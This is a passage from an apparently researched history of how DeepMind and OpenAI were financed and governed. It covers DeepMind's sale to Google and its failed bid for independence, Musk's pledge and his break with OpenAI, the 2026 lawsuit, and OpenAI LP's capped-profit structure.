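Of the sale terms, the one keeping DeepMind in London has lasted best. The company is still based there, although Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that engineers see power moving to California and worry about losing Hassabis. Google disputes this. The founders began seeking stronger independence within about a year of the sale, which suggests that they did not think the original terms were enough.

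### What Founders Fund made

By Pulse's figures, Founders Fund's 27.4% stake was worth about $178 million if Google paid $650 million, or about $109 million if it paid $400 million, the lowest price reported in the press.

The firm's exact profit depends on what it paid in the second round. If it had bought the entire £15 million round, it would have spent about $35 million across all three rounds, and the $178 million would have been about five times its investment. Tallinn's fund also took part in that round, so the firm spent less and its true multiple was higher. It made this return in a little over three years, a very good result for a firm that had refused to lead the last round.

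The estimate assumes that Google paid the whole $650 million to shareholders in proportion to their shares. Buyers often hold back part of the price to cover later claims, or reserve part for employees who stay, and either would have reduced or delayed what Founders Fund received. The estimate also leaves out fees, taxes and the partners' share of the profit.

Special rights attached to the investors' shares probably made little difference. According to the 2012 return, holders of second-round shares could convert them into ordinary shares. At the sale price, an ordinary share was worth about £24, nearly seven times what those investors had paid, so they had a strong reason to convert. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2014) lists holdings as ordinary shares and dates their transfer to 17 March 2014.

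### Was DeepMind forced to sell?

*Two great recent startup stories* repeats the common view that DeepMind "felt compelled to sell" to get the capital, data and computing it needed. A stronger version of this view is that DeepMind sold because it lacked patient capital (investors willing to wait decades for a return). The main evidence for the stronger version is the failed third funding round.

DeepMind's £32 million in the bank is the main evidence that it was in no danger of closing in January 2014. If each of fifty researchers cost £150,000 a year, including computers and office space, the company would have spent £7.5 million a year and could have lasted more than four years without raising more money. Even if half of the cash had arrived only with the December share issue, the other half would have lasted about two years. DeepMind could not have grown much on that budget, though, and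 rivals were starting to offer AI researchers very high salaries.

This fits Hassabis's own account that he wasn't keen on joining Google, but wanted its computers and was tired of fundraising taking time away from research. Founders have an interest in describing a sale as a choice, so his word alone isn't enough, but the cash balance and his refusal of Facebook's bonuses both support him.

But the lack of patient investors helped make selling the better choice. Hassabis was tired of fundraising, partly because his most loyal investor had failed to persuade his own firm to back the company, and he had to rely on someone else's computers because no venture investor had offered to buy as many as he needed. Mallaby disagrees with critics in London who say that Britain lost DeepMind cheaply. He told Ferriss that Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the following decade.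 At almost $1 billion a year, the full $65 million that DeepMind failed to raise would have lasted less than four weeks.

Nobody in 2013 could have known that Google would spend so much on DeepMind, and DeepMind could have done useful work for far less. But Hassabis had seen enough to expect that each funding round would be larger than the last and that investors would ask the same question about products every time.

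## DeepMind's search for outside money to leave Google, 2015–2019

Less than three years after selling DeepMind, its founders were again asking rich people for money, this time to get the company out of Google. They called the effort Project Mario. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was the anchor investor and pledged $1 billion. The effort failed even though he was willing to pay. Most of the detail again comes from Mallaby's biography. Newspaper reports support the outline but give different dates for when the effort ended.

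### The safety board meets once

When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to an independent ethics and safety board, which took more than eighteen months to meet. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, write that the board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room just outside Elon Musk's office at SpaceX. According to a longer version of their article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), the people there included Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt from Google. The outsiders included Musk, Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival.

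In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Mustafa Suleyman warned that AI could spread disinformation and destroy so many jobs that the public would blame Google, which would then have to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it took away.

The board never met again. Page and Musk had already fallen out over AI at Musk's birthday party that July. The people who cared enough about AGI to oversee a lab were also the most likely to fund another, and by the end of the year Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI, a new rival to Google's AI work. After that, Google could hardly brief them on DeepMind's unpublished research.

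DeepMind had more success with a smaller board. An article on the Oxford Martin School website describes a separate panel for its health projects, which first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*. But letting a panel review work with hospitals was a much smaller concession for Google than letting outsiders judge how it used AGI would have been.

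### Three, three and three

The founders next proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company that Google's leaders had announced four days before the SpaceX meeting) and three independents. Either side would have needed the votes of two independents to win a disagreement. The method of choosing the independents therefore mattered as much as the number of seats, because a side that could choose two of them would probably have a majority.

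Ownership was a harder problem because Alphabet would still have held all of DeepMind's shares and could have dismissed any of the directors. The founders would have needed Alphabet to sign a separate agreement limiting that power, and someone able to enforce it.

This is probably why the fallback plan did away with shares. The founders would take DeepMind out of Google and turn it into a company limited by guarantee, supported by $5 billion in pledges. They believed that a single corporation should not control AI this powerful, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-out as another option they put to Google.

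### What $5 billion would have bought

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company closes with debts. Members usually have one vote each and can appoint and dismiss directors. Many British charities use this form, but it doesn't prevent a company from earning a lot of money. Bupa, a large health insurer, also uses it. Under DeepMind's plan, the company would pay no dividends and would keep any surplus.

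A backer could have asked for membership, a board seat or early access to the research, but could not have sold any of these rights for a profit. A backer would have owned none of the new DeepMind, so the expected financial return was zero no matter how likely or how large its success was.

This ruled out anyone investing for financial return, including those who believed, against prevailing opinion, that AGI shares were underpriced. Backers who wanted a say over safety or a strong competitor to Google could still have joined, as could a government that wanted the lab to stay British. A cloud company might also have given money in the hope of getting it back as payment for computing, but that would have left DeepMind dependent on another technology company, the situation its founders were trying to escape.

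The structure would also have made it harder to keep staff. Start-ups often make up for lower salaries with shares that could become valuable, and Alphabet could offer shares that employees could sell straight away. A company limited by guarantee has no shares, so DeepMind would have had to compete for researchers on salary and mission alone.

At the rate Google went on to spend on DeepMind, the $5 billion in pledges would have lasted about five years, or perhaps somewhat longer, since costs were lower in the early years. If Alphabet had wanted $2 billion for DeepMind's technology, the remaining $3 billion would have lasted about three years. Once the money ran out, DeepMind would have needed more donations, loans or paying customers.

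### Hoffman's pledge

Hoffman committed $1 billion in January 2017. He was unusually well placed to do so because Microsoft had completed its purchase of LinkedIn the month before. Given the structure, he can't have done it to make money from DeepMind. He had seen at SpaceX how Google's leaders responded to the founders' worries, and he was already supporting OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Both commitments fit the founders' view that no single company should control AGI. They also gave Google stronger competition, though there is no sign that this was his aim.

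DeepMind's advisers thought that other investors would follow a backer as famous as Hoffman. This was reasonable, because a billionaire who was asked for $500 million might worry that agreeing was a mistake if nobody else had, and Hoffman's name would have eased that worry. He also knew many of the people the founders would need to ask.

In a venture round, an anchor investor who agrees to pay a certain price reassures others that the shares are worth it. Project Mario had no share price. Hoffman could show other donors that a well-informed person thought the cause was worth $1 billion, but each of them still had to decide whether they cared about it as much as he did. His pledge covered a fifth of the target, so the founders needed four more of that size or many smaller ones.

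Donors would have owed nothing unless DeepMind left Google. This made pledging easier, since a donor who expected Google to block the departure could promise a large sum at little risk. It also made the pledges less useful in negotiating with Google, which could see that the money depended on its consent.

### Why Google could refuse

DeepMind's main obstacle was its owner, Google. An anchor investor can get other investors to stop waiting for one another, but Google held DeepMind's contracts and intellectual property (the patents, code and other legal rights to its work). Even if the founders had raised all $5 billion, they could not have taken any of this with them unless Google agreed.

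The founders could have resigned and started again. Hoffman's money would have paid for new computers and salaries, but the new lab would have had to rebuild its software, and some staff might have had contracts that delayed their move. The threat to leave still gave the founders leverage, because Google had bought DeepMind mainly for its people. According to the New York Times article that ABS News Service carried, the founders tried to break away in 2017, and Google responded by raising salaries and stock awards for them and their staff. They stayed. Google's response was sensible because the stock gave every researcher who accepted it a new reason not to leave for a new lab.

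Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015, considered AI central to the company's future, and DeepMind's success made him even less likely to let it go. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about ten years earlier than most researchers expected. A result like this makes it easier for a lab to raise money, but if the lab already has an owner, it also raises the price the owner would demand, and Pichai may not have been willing to sell at any price.

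The founders' remaining option was to sue, perhaps by arguing that Google had broken its promises about the ethics board, but Hassabis was reluctant. A case could have taken years, during which DeepMind would have depended on Google for all its money and computers. English courts also usually award damages for a broken contract, so the founders might have won money without getting DeepMind back.

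### How the talks ended

Lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's book. Suleyman, who with Hassabis had recruited Hoffman, was on leave by August 2019 after controversy over some of the projects he led, Turner and Bergen (2019) reported in *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab*. His absence left DeepMind without its most experienced negotiator, though Turner and Bergen don't connect his leave with the talks.

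The Wall Street Journal dates the end later, to April 2021, when it says Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over. Most likely, the plan to leave with outside money had ended by 2019, while talks about more independence within Alphabet continued for another two years. Hassabis also said on the call that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had once asked for a board on which Alphabet would have had three of the nine votes.

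Hassabis still ran DeepMind and could argue with Google's leaders from the inside, which for some years looked like a fair substitute for legal independence. When Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, in April 2023, Google DeepMind's announcement named Hassabis chief executive of the combined unit. In August 2026 he gave up that job to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him as head of the unit, reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

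Hassabis said he had decided on the change himself so that he could concentrate on the larger questions about AGI. But an engineer quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said colleagues were upset about "losing some of the separation from Alphabet", and another said reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for a while.

The founders were arguably lucky that they failed to leave Google. According to the Axios article on financing, Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying much about revenue, while OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The whole $5 billion would have covered a little over four months of losses at that rate. But Google's money hasn't kept DeepMind ahead. By August 2026 its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, and some company sources partly blamed low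 morale.

### Before and after a sale

Hoffman's $1 billion was about one and a half times what Google had paid for DeepMind three years earlier, and more than fifteen times the $65 million the founders had failed to raise in 2013. At the share prices investors paid that year, $65 million would have bought roughly 40% of the company. An investor with 40% could have blocked changes to the company's constitution and probably negotiated a veto over any sale. By 2017, Hoffman needed Alphabet's permission to get either the shares or those rights.

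| What a backer might want | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | DeepMind could issue new ones | Alphabet had to agree |
| A board seat | The founders could offer one with the investment | Alphabet had to agree |
| A veto over a sale or military use | The backer could make it a condition of investing | Alphabet had to accept limits on its own property |
| Influence by withholding money | Strong when DeepMind needed another round | Weak, because Alphabet was paying |

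The founders' position changed in the same way. In 2013 they could refuse a buyer who rejected their terms, but after the sale they had no other bidder. They had turned down Mark Zuckerberg, who, according to Metz and colleagues, offered them a bigger payout but would not accept the ban on military use or the independent board.

To protect DeepMind's independence, an early investor would have needed both a large stake and a willingness to turn down the profit on it, and in 2013 no investor had both. Founders Fund had the largest stake but little reason to block a sale at several times what it had paid. Musk wanted to stop the sale but owned only about 3%.

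A backer with both would also have needed rights that survived a later sale. One way to secure such rights is a golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions and stays with an outside trust when the rest of the company is sold. A buyer would presumably pay less for a company with such a share. DeepMind's founders got promises from Google instead. A July 2026 commentary, *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, argues that Google has since broken its promise on military use by letting the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons.

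## OpenAI's donors and Musk's billion-dollar pledge, 2015–2018

OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so the founders asked for donations. They relied most on Elon Musk, who had owned a small stake in DeepMind and failed to stop its sale to Google. Musk promised to make up the difference if other donors gave less than $1 billion. He paid about $38 million, stopped in 2017 during a dispute over who would control the lab, and left its board in February 2018. He later sued, and the case made many of the founders' emails and private notes public. This record is much fuller than the one for DeepMind, but the two sides in the lawsuit chose many of the best-known extracts.

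### A lab to compete with Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, emailed Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

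Altman sent a fuller plan in June. The lab would start with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI. Five people, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it "for the good of the world" when the answer wasn't obvious. Researchers would get a competitive salary and shares in Y Combinator, so their upside wouldn't depend on what they built. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict between safety and profit. He added that even if Musk had no time, his public support would probably help with recruiting. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

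The announcement the two men drafted in December described a lab "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns", which would work for humanity as a whole and keep a few people from controlling AI. This pitch could not attract anyone who wanted a profit, but it gave researchers a reason to turn down better-paid jobs.

The word "open" in OpenAI's name also helped with hiring. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped build the Toronto image-recognition network of 2012, told Musk that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He wrote that sharing the science was the right short-term strategy for recruitment but that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, to which Musk replied "Yup".

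Musk doubted the legal structure from the start. In November 2015 he told Altman that paying people in Y Combinator stock muddied their incentives, and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI now cites this email as evidence that he never insisted on a pure nonprofit.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

In October 2015 Altman proposed starting with a $100 million commitment and asked Musk whether he could donate $30 million over the next five years. He hoped to have Gates "locked down next week" but expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI lab. He also suggested that a safety board, initially himself and Musk, serve as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Musk replied that governance was critical because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction.

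A month later Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. Musk replied that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He said they should announce a $1 billion commitment and promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in the post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*.

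Musk added $900 million because of how the lab would look to outsiders. He later told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent, and a researcher thinking of leaving Google would want to know that the new lab could survive. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who moved to Tesla, later put DeepMind's 2016 operating costs at around $250 million, not counting computing. At that rate, $100 million would have lasted less than five months and $1 billion four years.

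Announcing $1 billion may also have made the money harder to raise. An anchor's commitment usually draws in other money, but a lab that has just announced such a large sum doesn't look short of cash, and any donor who knew of Musk's promise could assume he would cover any shortfall.

On the morning of the announcement, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone. Musk offered to phone anyone who was wavering. The next day the lab raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, to $275,000, still well below the roughly $1.25 million a year that Facebook had verbally offered one of them.

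### What Musk and the other donors paid

| Figure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman's original target | $100 million |
| Commitment announced at the launch | $1 billion |
| Musk's donations, by his own account at trial | About $38 million |
| Musk's donations, by OpenAI's account | Less than $45 million |
| Musk's donations, by his 2023 post on X | $100 million |
| Other donors, by OpenAI's account | More than $90 million |

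According to PBS, Musk gave the $38 million between December 2015 and May 2017. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that he gave money every quarter and also paid the rent on an office building. The rent may explain why OpenAI uses a slightly higher ceiling of $45 million, though $38 million is below that ceiling anyway.

If the $30 million Altman requested was Musk's share of the first $100 million, Musk gave more in eighteen months than Altman had asked him to give in five years. But he gave less than 4% of the $1 billion he had told the lab to announce. All the donors together gave roughly $135 million, leaving a shortfall of about $865 million that Musk had promised to cover.

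Whether he broke that promise is less clear. He made it in an email that set no deadline, and in 2016 OpenAI had a few dozen employees and no use for $1 billion. When OpenAI's lawyer pressed him at trial about the money he had not given, Musk said he had lost confidence in the lab's leaders.

Musk also felt that others had let him down. In Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complains that he had expected to be "one piece" of the funding but had given 70% of the cash. He said that some people named on the website had given nothing and that Gates hadn't even stopped by the office. If $38 million was 70% of the cash, everyone else had given only about $16 million by then. More than $70 million of the other donors' money must therefore have come later, unless some of it was computing or other gifts in kind.

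### The cost of computing, 2017

OpenAI says its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take far more computing power than they had imagined. They were training a program to play the video game Dota 2, and it kept improving as they added computers. On 12 June Sutskever told Musk that researchers could now combine hundreds of chips to run one experiment a hundred times larger than before in about the same time. This meant, he said, that the smallest cluster that could compete was now 10 to 100 times bigger. He wanted ten times as many graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) within two months.

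A month later Sutskever explained why OpenAI needed faster computers. AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, he wrote, because people lose track of experiments that take longer. A lab with faster computers could train a larger model in those ten days. He asked to go from 600 processors to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million for the hardware and $5 million to $6 million to run it for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought less than $10 billion of hardware could be enough for AGI.

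Musk was giving about $25 million a year, so he could have paid the first bill himself. The $10 billion was more than 260 times everything he had donated. On 13 July Brockman wrote that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Brockman proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company that did research and made hardware from 2018. When the Dota program beat top professional players in one-on-one games on 11 August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

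### Musk's terms

The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating with Musk over the new company. Shivon Zilis, the go-between, reported in late August that Brockman and Sutskever would accept Musk having near-total control for two or three years if he put in the time. They would not accept one person having absolute control over a finished AGI. They also wanted to raise at least $200 million at the start. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

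The talks continued anyway. On 4 September Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. According to OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk said that he did not care about the shares personally but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. For his stake to reach that value without dilution, the company would have had to be worth between $133 billion and $160 billion.

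In an email on 13 September, Musk proposed a board on which he could appoint four directors and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would have the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called the least he was comfortable with.

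All but one of the existing directors had to agree to any new director, so Musk's four could have kept the board at seven, and kept their majority, for as long as he liked. The same rule protected his appointees from removal. He may well have meant to give up his majority, but the email didn't oblige him to.

Musk also wanted to be chief executive, at least at first, and OpenAI says he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for this purpose on 15 September. According to OpenAI's later posts, he wanted full control because he had been "burned" without it before, and he talked about his children controlling AGI when succession came up. The evidence for these last two claims is OpenAI's own account.

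On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had nearly accepted the terms because they wanted to work with Musk and were influenced by the prospect of a financial return in two or three years. But they objected that the terms gave him a path to absolute control over AGI, and that he had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, including one run by Demis Hassabis, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

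Musk replied within ten minutes that they could either leave and do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "a fool" giving them free money to create a start-up.

### Hoffman's money and the Tesla plan

Musk had last donated in May, so he seems to have skipped at least one quarterly payment. Reid Hoffman, who had pledged $1 billion to DeepMind's founders that January, gave OpenAI enough to cover salaries and running costs. OpenAI doesn't say how much he gave.

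In October, according to OpenAI, Musk asked for two more board seats, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time, and an agreement not to recruit each other's staff. They never accepted, worrying that they would be stuck in a nonprofit that could not raise enough while Musk started a rival. Altman thought donations could bring in tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. In his notes, Brockman estimated that they could need at most $150 million for 2018, about six times what Musk had been giving each year.

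Musk now argued that only Tesla, his electric-car company, could pay for AGI. OpenAI says he offered it an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow, but its staff did not want to work at Tesla. The founders instead considered an initial coin offering (a public sale of digital tokens) to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support it, and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

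Karpathy explained the reasoning for the Tesla plan in an email to Musk that night. He wrote that OpenAI could not match Google's spending and that, if it kept publishing its research, it might even be helping Google for free. He argued that building a product from scratch would distract the researchers, whereas Tesla already had customers and factories, so self-driving cars could pay for the AI work. Musk forwarded the email to the others, adding that Karpathy was "exactly right", though he thought the chance of counterbalancing Google was small even with the Tesla plan.

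Brockman concluded from his talks with possible backers that they would put in far more money if they could own a stake. He told Musk that they were willing to donate, but had a "very large appetite" for investing. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 and told staff that he would pursue AGI at Tesla. That December he said that OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year.

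### Two accounts of the same year

Musk says Altman and Brockman persuaded him to fund a charity and then turned it into a business without his knowledge. OpenAI says he agreed to a for-profit, wanted to own and run it, and left when the others refused.

The emails support OpenAI's account of summer 2017. According to notes of a call that September, Musk talked about moving from a nonprofit to an "essentially philanthropic endeavor" that would also be a "B-corp or C-corp or something", meaning some form of for-profit company. Musk's lawyers quoted only the words about philanthropy. Musk also said that the nonprofit should continue to exist "in some form", which is compatible with both sides' accounts.

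The evidence from after 20 September is more favorable to Musk. On 21 September Altman told him that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, and Zilis passed on word that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with it too. But Brockman wrote in a September entry, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and on 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". He added that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him. According to Fortune, Brockman wrote this after he and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit.

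OpenAI replies that Brockman was worrying about accepting Musk's conditions and later changing their minds, and that they rejected the conditions for this reason. In OpenAI's longer extracts, he does write that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because it would be a lie if they converted three months later. This makes a planned fraud in 2015 look unlikely, but it also makes it harder to believe that Musk knew everything they were thinking in late 2017.

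### The trial

Musk first sued in early 2024, and on 5 August that year he filed the case that later went to trial. He claimed that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use gifts for the purpose they were given for, and that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense. He accused Microsoft, which became OpenAI's partner in 2019, of helping. He wanted $150 billion in damages, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* (2026) also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

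Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Fortune that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends a gift can generally do nothing except stop giving, unless the charity lied when it took the money. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial because whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she said that a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to convert OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*.

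The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026. SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes Altman's testimony that he felt Musk "had abandoned us". On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm had occurred before those dates. OpenAI had sent Musk a draft before announcing its capped-profit company in March 2019, and he asked only that OpenAI state clearly that he had no financial interest.

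The jury was advisory, because the claims sought remedies that a judge decides on grounds of fairness. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day and issued a written order on 20 May. Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that Musk had sued too late, so neither they nor the judge decided whether Altman had made the promise, whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached such a trust. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

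Musk could not appeal straight away, because his antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal early. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a legal review that covers filings up to 10 August, she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute. Musk's company xAI has appealed to a higher court in a different case, about trade secrets.

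### What Musk's name bought, and what it cost

OpenAI got most of the benefit of Musk's name in its first few months, when it had no results and was competing with Google for researchers. His reputation and the $1 billion pledge made the lab look likely to last. Recruits who joined for those reasons did not leave when he stopped paying, and by 2017 the lab had 55 employees and a program that could beat professional Dota players.

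Musk's backing may also have helped OpenAI with suppliers. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on condition that OpenAI help promote Microsoft's cloud service. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous. Altman replied within half an hour that he had felt the same and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the condition. Musk still wanted no contract, and four days later Microsoft was offering a deal that either side could end at any time.

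Relying on Musk caused other problems. OpenAI says that in early 2017 he asked it to send a team to help fix Tesla's self-driving software. Sutskever, Brockman and two others spent significant time on it, and Tesla then hired one of them, Karpathy. When Musk stopped giving money that autumn, the lab needed someone else to pay its staff. The other founders also had to negotiate who would control AGI with Musk, who paid most of their bills, and they admit they nearly agreed to terms they thought dangerous.

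Musk's position was weak as well. His $38 million was a donation, so it gave him no shares or votes to keep after a quarrel, and his main source of power was the money he had not yet given. This may help explain why he asked for so much control when OpenAI began planning a company with shares. Once Hoffman had covered the salaries, withholding money gave Musk much less leverage, and in December 2018 Altman could tell him that OpenAI had enough money for about the next two years.

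## OpenAI's first investors and the limit on their returns, 2018–2019

In the year after Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, Sam Altman and his colleagues designed a company that could sell stakes to investors while the nonprofit stayed in charge. Its most unusual feature was a limit on how much investors could earn.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that he heard about the plan over dinner with Altman in 2018. According to GeekWire, he learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million and that Altman was leaving Y Combinator to run the lab full time. Scott had never seen a structure like the one Altman described, and he called it "surprising and interesting".

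### OpenAI LP

OpenAI (2019) announced its new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners supply money but have little say. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners.

Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the partnership's duty to the OpenAI Charter, the lab's statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about paying investors.

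The company could spend its income on research before paying any returns. If the board then decided to pay money out, investors and employees could receive it up to their caps, and the nonprofit would get everything above that. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether investors would be paid before employees.

The paperwork began with a warning in a large purple box. According to the version for OpenAI Global, LLC, a company that OpenAI later added to its structure, investors could lose all their money and would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", and it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Aestas, LLC (2023), a vehicle for investing in OpenAI, also told its members that OpenAI could reinvest all its cash "without any obligation" to them.

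The warning was fair, but OpenAI's first investors were not making donations, since they could earn up to 100 times their money. Backers of DeepMind's plan to leave Google, by contrast, would have earned nothing however well the lab did.

### When a 100-times cap matters

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could get back at most $1 billion, or 100 times the investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Without dilution, a stake's value rises in proportion to the company's, so a stake of any size would reach the cap when the company was worth 100 times its post-money valuation (its value just after the investment).

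The table shows what happens to $10 million invested at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, which buys 1% of the company. It treats the stake like ordinary shares and ignores later dilution.

| Value of the company | Value of 1% without a cap | Investor's return | Excess for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
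| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

Dilution raises the company valuation at which the cap takes effect. If the company later sold a 20% stake in each of five rounds, the investor's 1% would shrink to about 0.33%, and the cap would not take effect until the company was worth about $305 billion.

Venture investors rarely make anywhere near 100 times their investment. With returns capped at that multiple, Sequoia would still have made $1.25 billion from its $12.5 million investment in Google.

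The cap therefore makes little difference to most investors' calculations. Suppose an investor thinks the company has a 2% chance of becoming worth $100 billion and a 0.1% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion. The 1% stake has an expected value of $30 million without the cap and $21 million with it, still more than twice the price. If the investor ignores the trillion-dollar outcome, the expected value is $20 million with or without the cap.

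Someone who invests only because of that outcome loses much more. If they see a 1% chance of $1 trillion and no other way to make money, the cap cuts the stake's expected value from $100 million to $10 million, which is what they paid. OpenAI said it expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The cap was high by venture standards, but it would have cut investors' returns sharply if OpenAI had come close to creating that much value.

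### Khosla and Hoffman

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was the first venture capitalist to invest in OpenAI. His firm, Khosla Ventures, put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026) describes the stake as 5% of the company. The cap limited the firm's return to $5 billion, the value of an undiluted 5% stake if the company were worth $100 billion.

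Khosla told Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, that his OpenAI investment was twice as large as any first investment he had made in 40 years (Lichtenberg, *‘He wanted to be CEO’*, 2026). He sent his own investors a letter of apology, saying he was going ahead but realised "how foolhardy this looks". In an earlier talk reported by Fortune (2023), he said OpenAI's governance had made the investment "almost impossible to diligence", or vet beforehand.

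Khosla's stated reason was more about rivalry and national interest than profit. Google was strong in AI, and the Chinese company Baidu had opened an office near Google's headquarters and was hiring engineers there. Khosla thought the West needed another AI effort and did not want China to dominate. He gave this explanation seven years later, when the investment was famous, but the apology suggests he did not expect his investors to find the financial case obvious.

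Khosla also said that Altman had "no other source" of money, but this is an exaggeration, since OpenAI's announcement also names Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation as an investor. The announcement doesn't give an amount, but Surf Wiki credits Hoffman with leading the investment. He had already paid the lab's bills after Musk stopped giving, and he sat on the nonprofit's board. His foundation could also accept the warning about donations more easily than a venture fund, because it existed to give money away.

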